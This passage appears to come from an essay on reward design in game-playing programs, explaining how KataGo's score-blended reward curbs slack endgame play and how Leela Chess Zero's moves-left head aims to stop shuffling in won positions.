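*x* is the final lead in points, *x*₀ is the lead the program predicts when it starts searching for a move, and *b* is the width of the board. The weight *c* was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The curve flattens at both ends, so the program gains little by trying for an unlikely, very large win.

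Suppose KataGo predicts a 20-point win on a full-size board, where *b* is 19. One move is certain to win by 20 points and another by 10. AlphaZero would value both at 1. With *c* at 0.4, KataGo values the first at 1 and the second at about 0.88, so it plays the first.

Near the expected score, KataGo may accept a chance of winning up to roughly 0.7 percentage points lower to gain one point, because an extra point is worth about 0.013 and the difference between winning and losing is 2. A tie-breaking rule would compare scores only when the chances of winning were exactly equal. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, confirms that the quantity KataGo maximises "blends winning and score".

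Wu's stated reasons were to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which one side starts with an advantage. KataGo's software description adds a third, "reducing slack play in the endgame when winning". These accounts support the view that the slack play came from indifference, but they are not a clean test of it, because the new reward was also part of KataGo's training and may have made the program better at endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) measures that skill separately by comparing the program with perfect play on endgame puzzles for which a solver has worked out the exact score and the best moves.

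Chess wins aren't scored by margin, but a program with a won position can still waste time. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. If ten moves all keep the win, a program that evaluates only the result has no basis for choosing the fastest one, and it may move its pieces back and forth, which players call shuffling.

In May 2020 the Lc0 developers announced a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how much longer the game will last (Lc0, 2020). Haque and colleagues (2021) list it among the Lc0 features that AlphaZero lacked. The developers wrote that the search could use the prediction to take a shorter route to a win, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'". They had only just begun to train networks with the new output, so the announcement contains their diagnosis but no result. If the diagnosis is right, a slight advantage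 for shorter wins should be enough to stop the shuffling, just as a charge of 0.01 was enough to move the indifferent arm from C to B. If Lc0 still shuffled despite that advantage, the developers would have to consider that it could not find the quick win.
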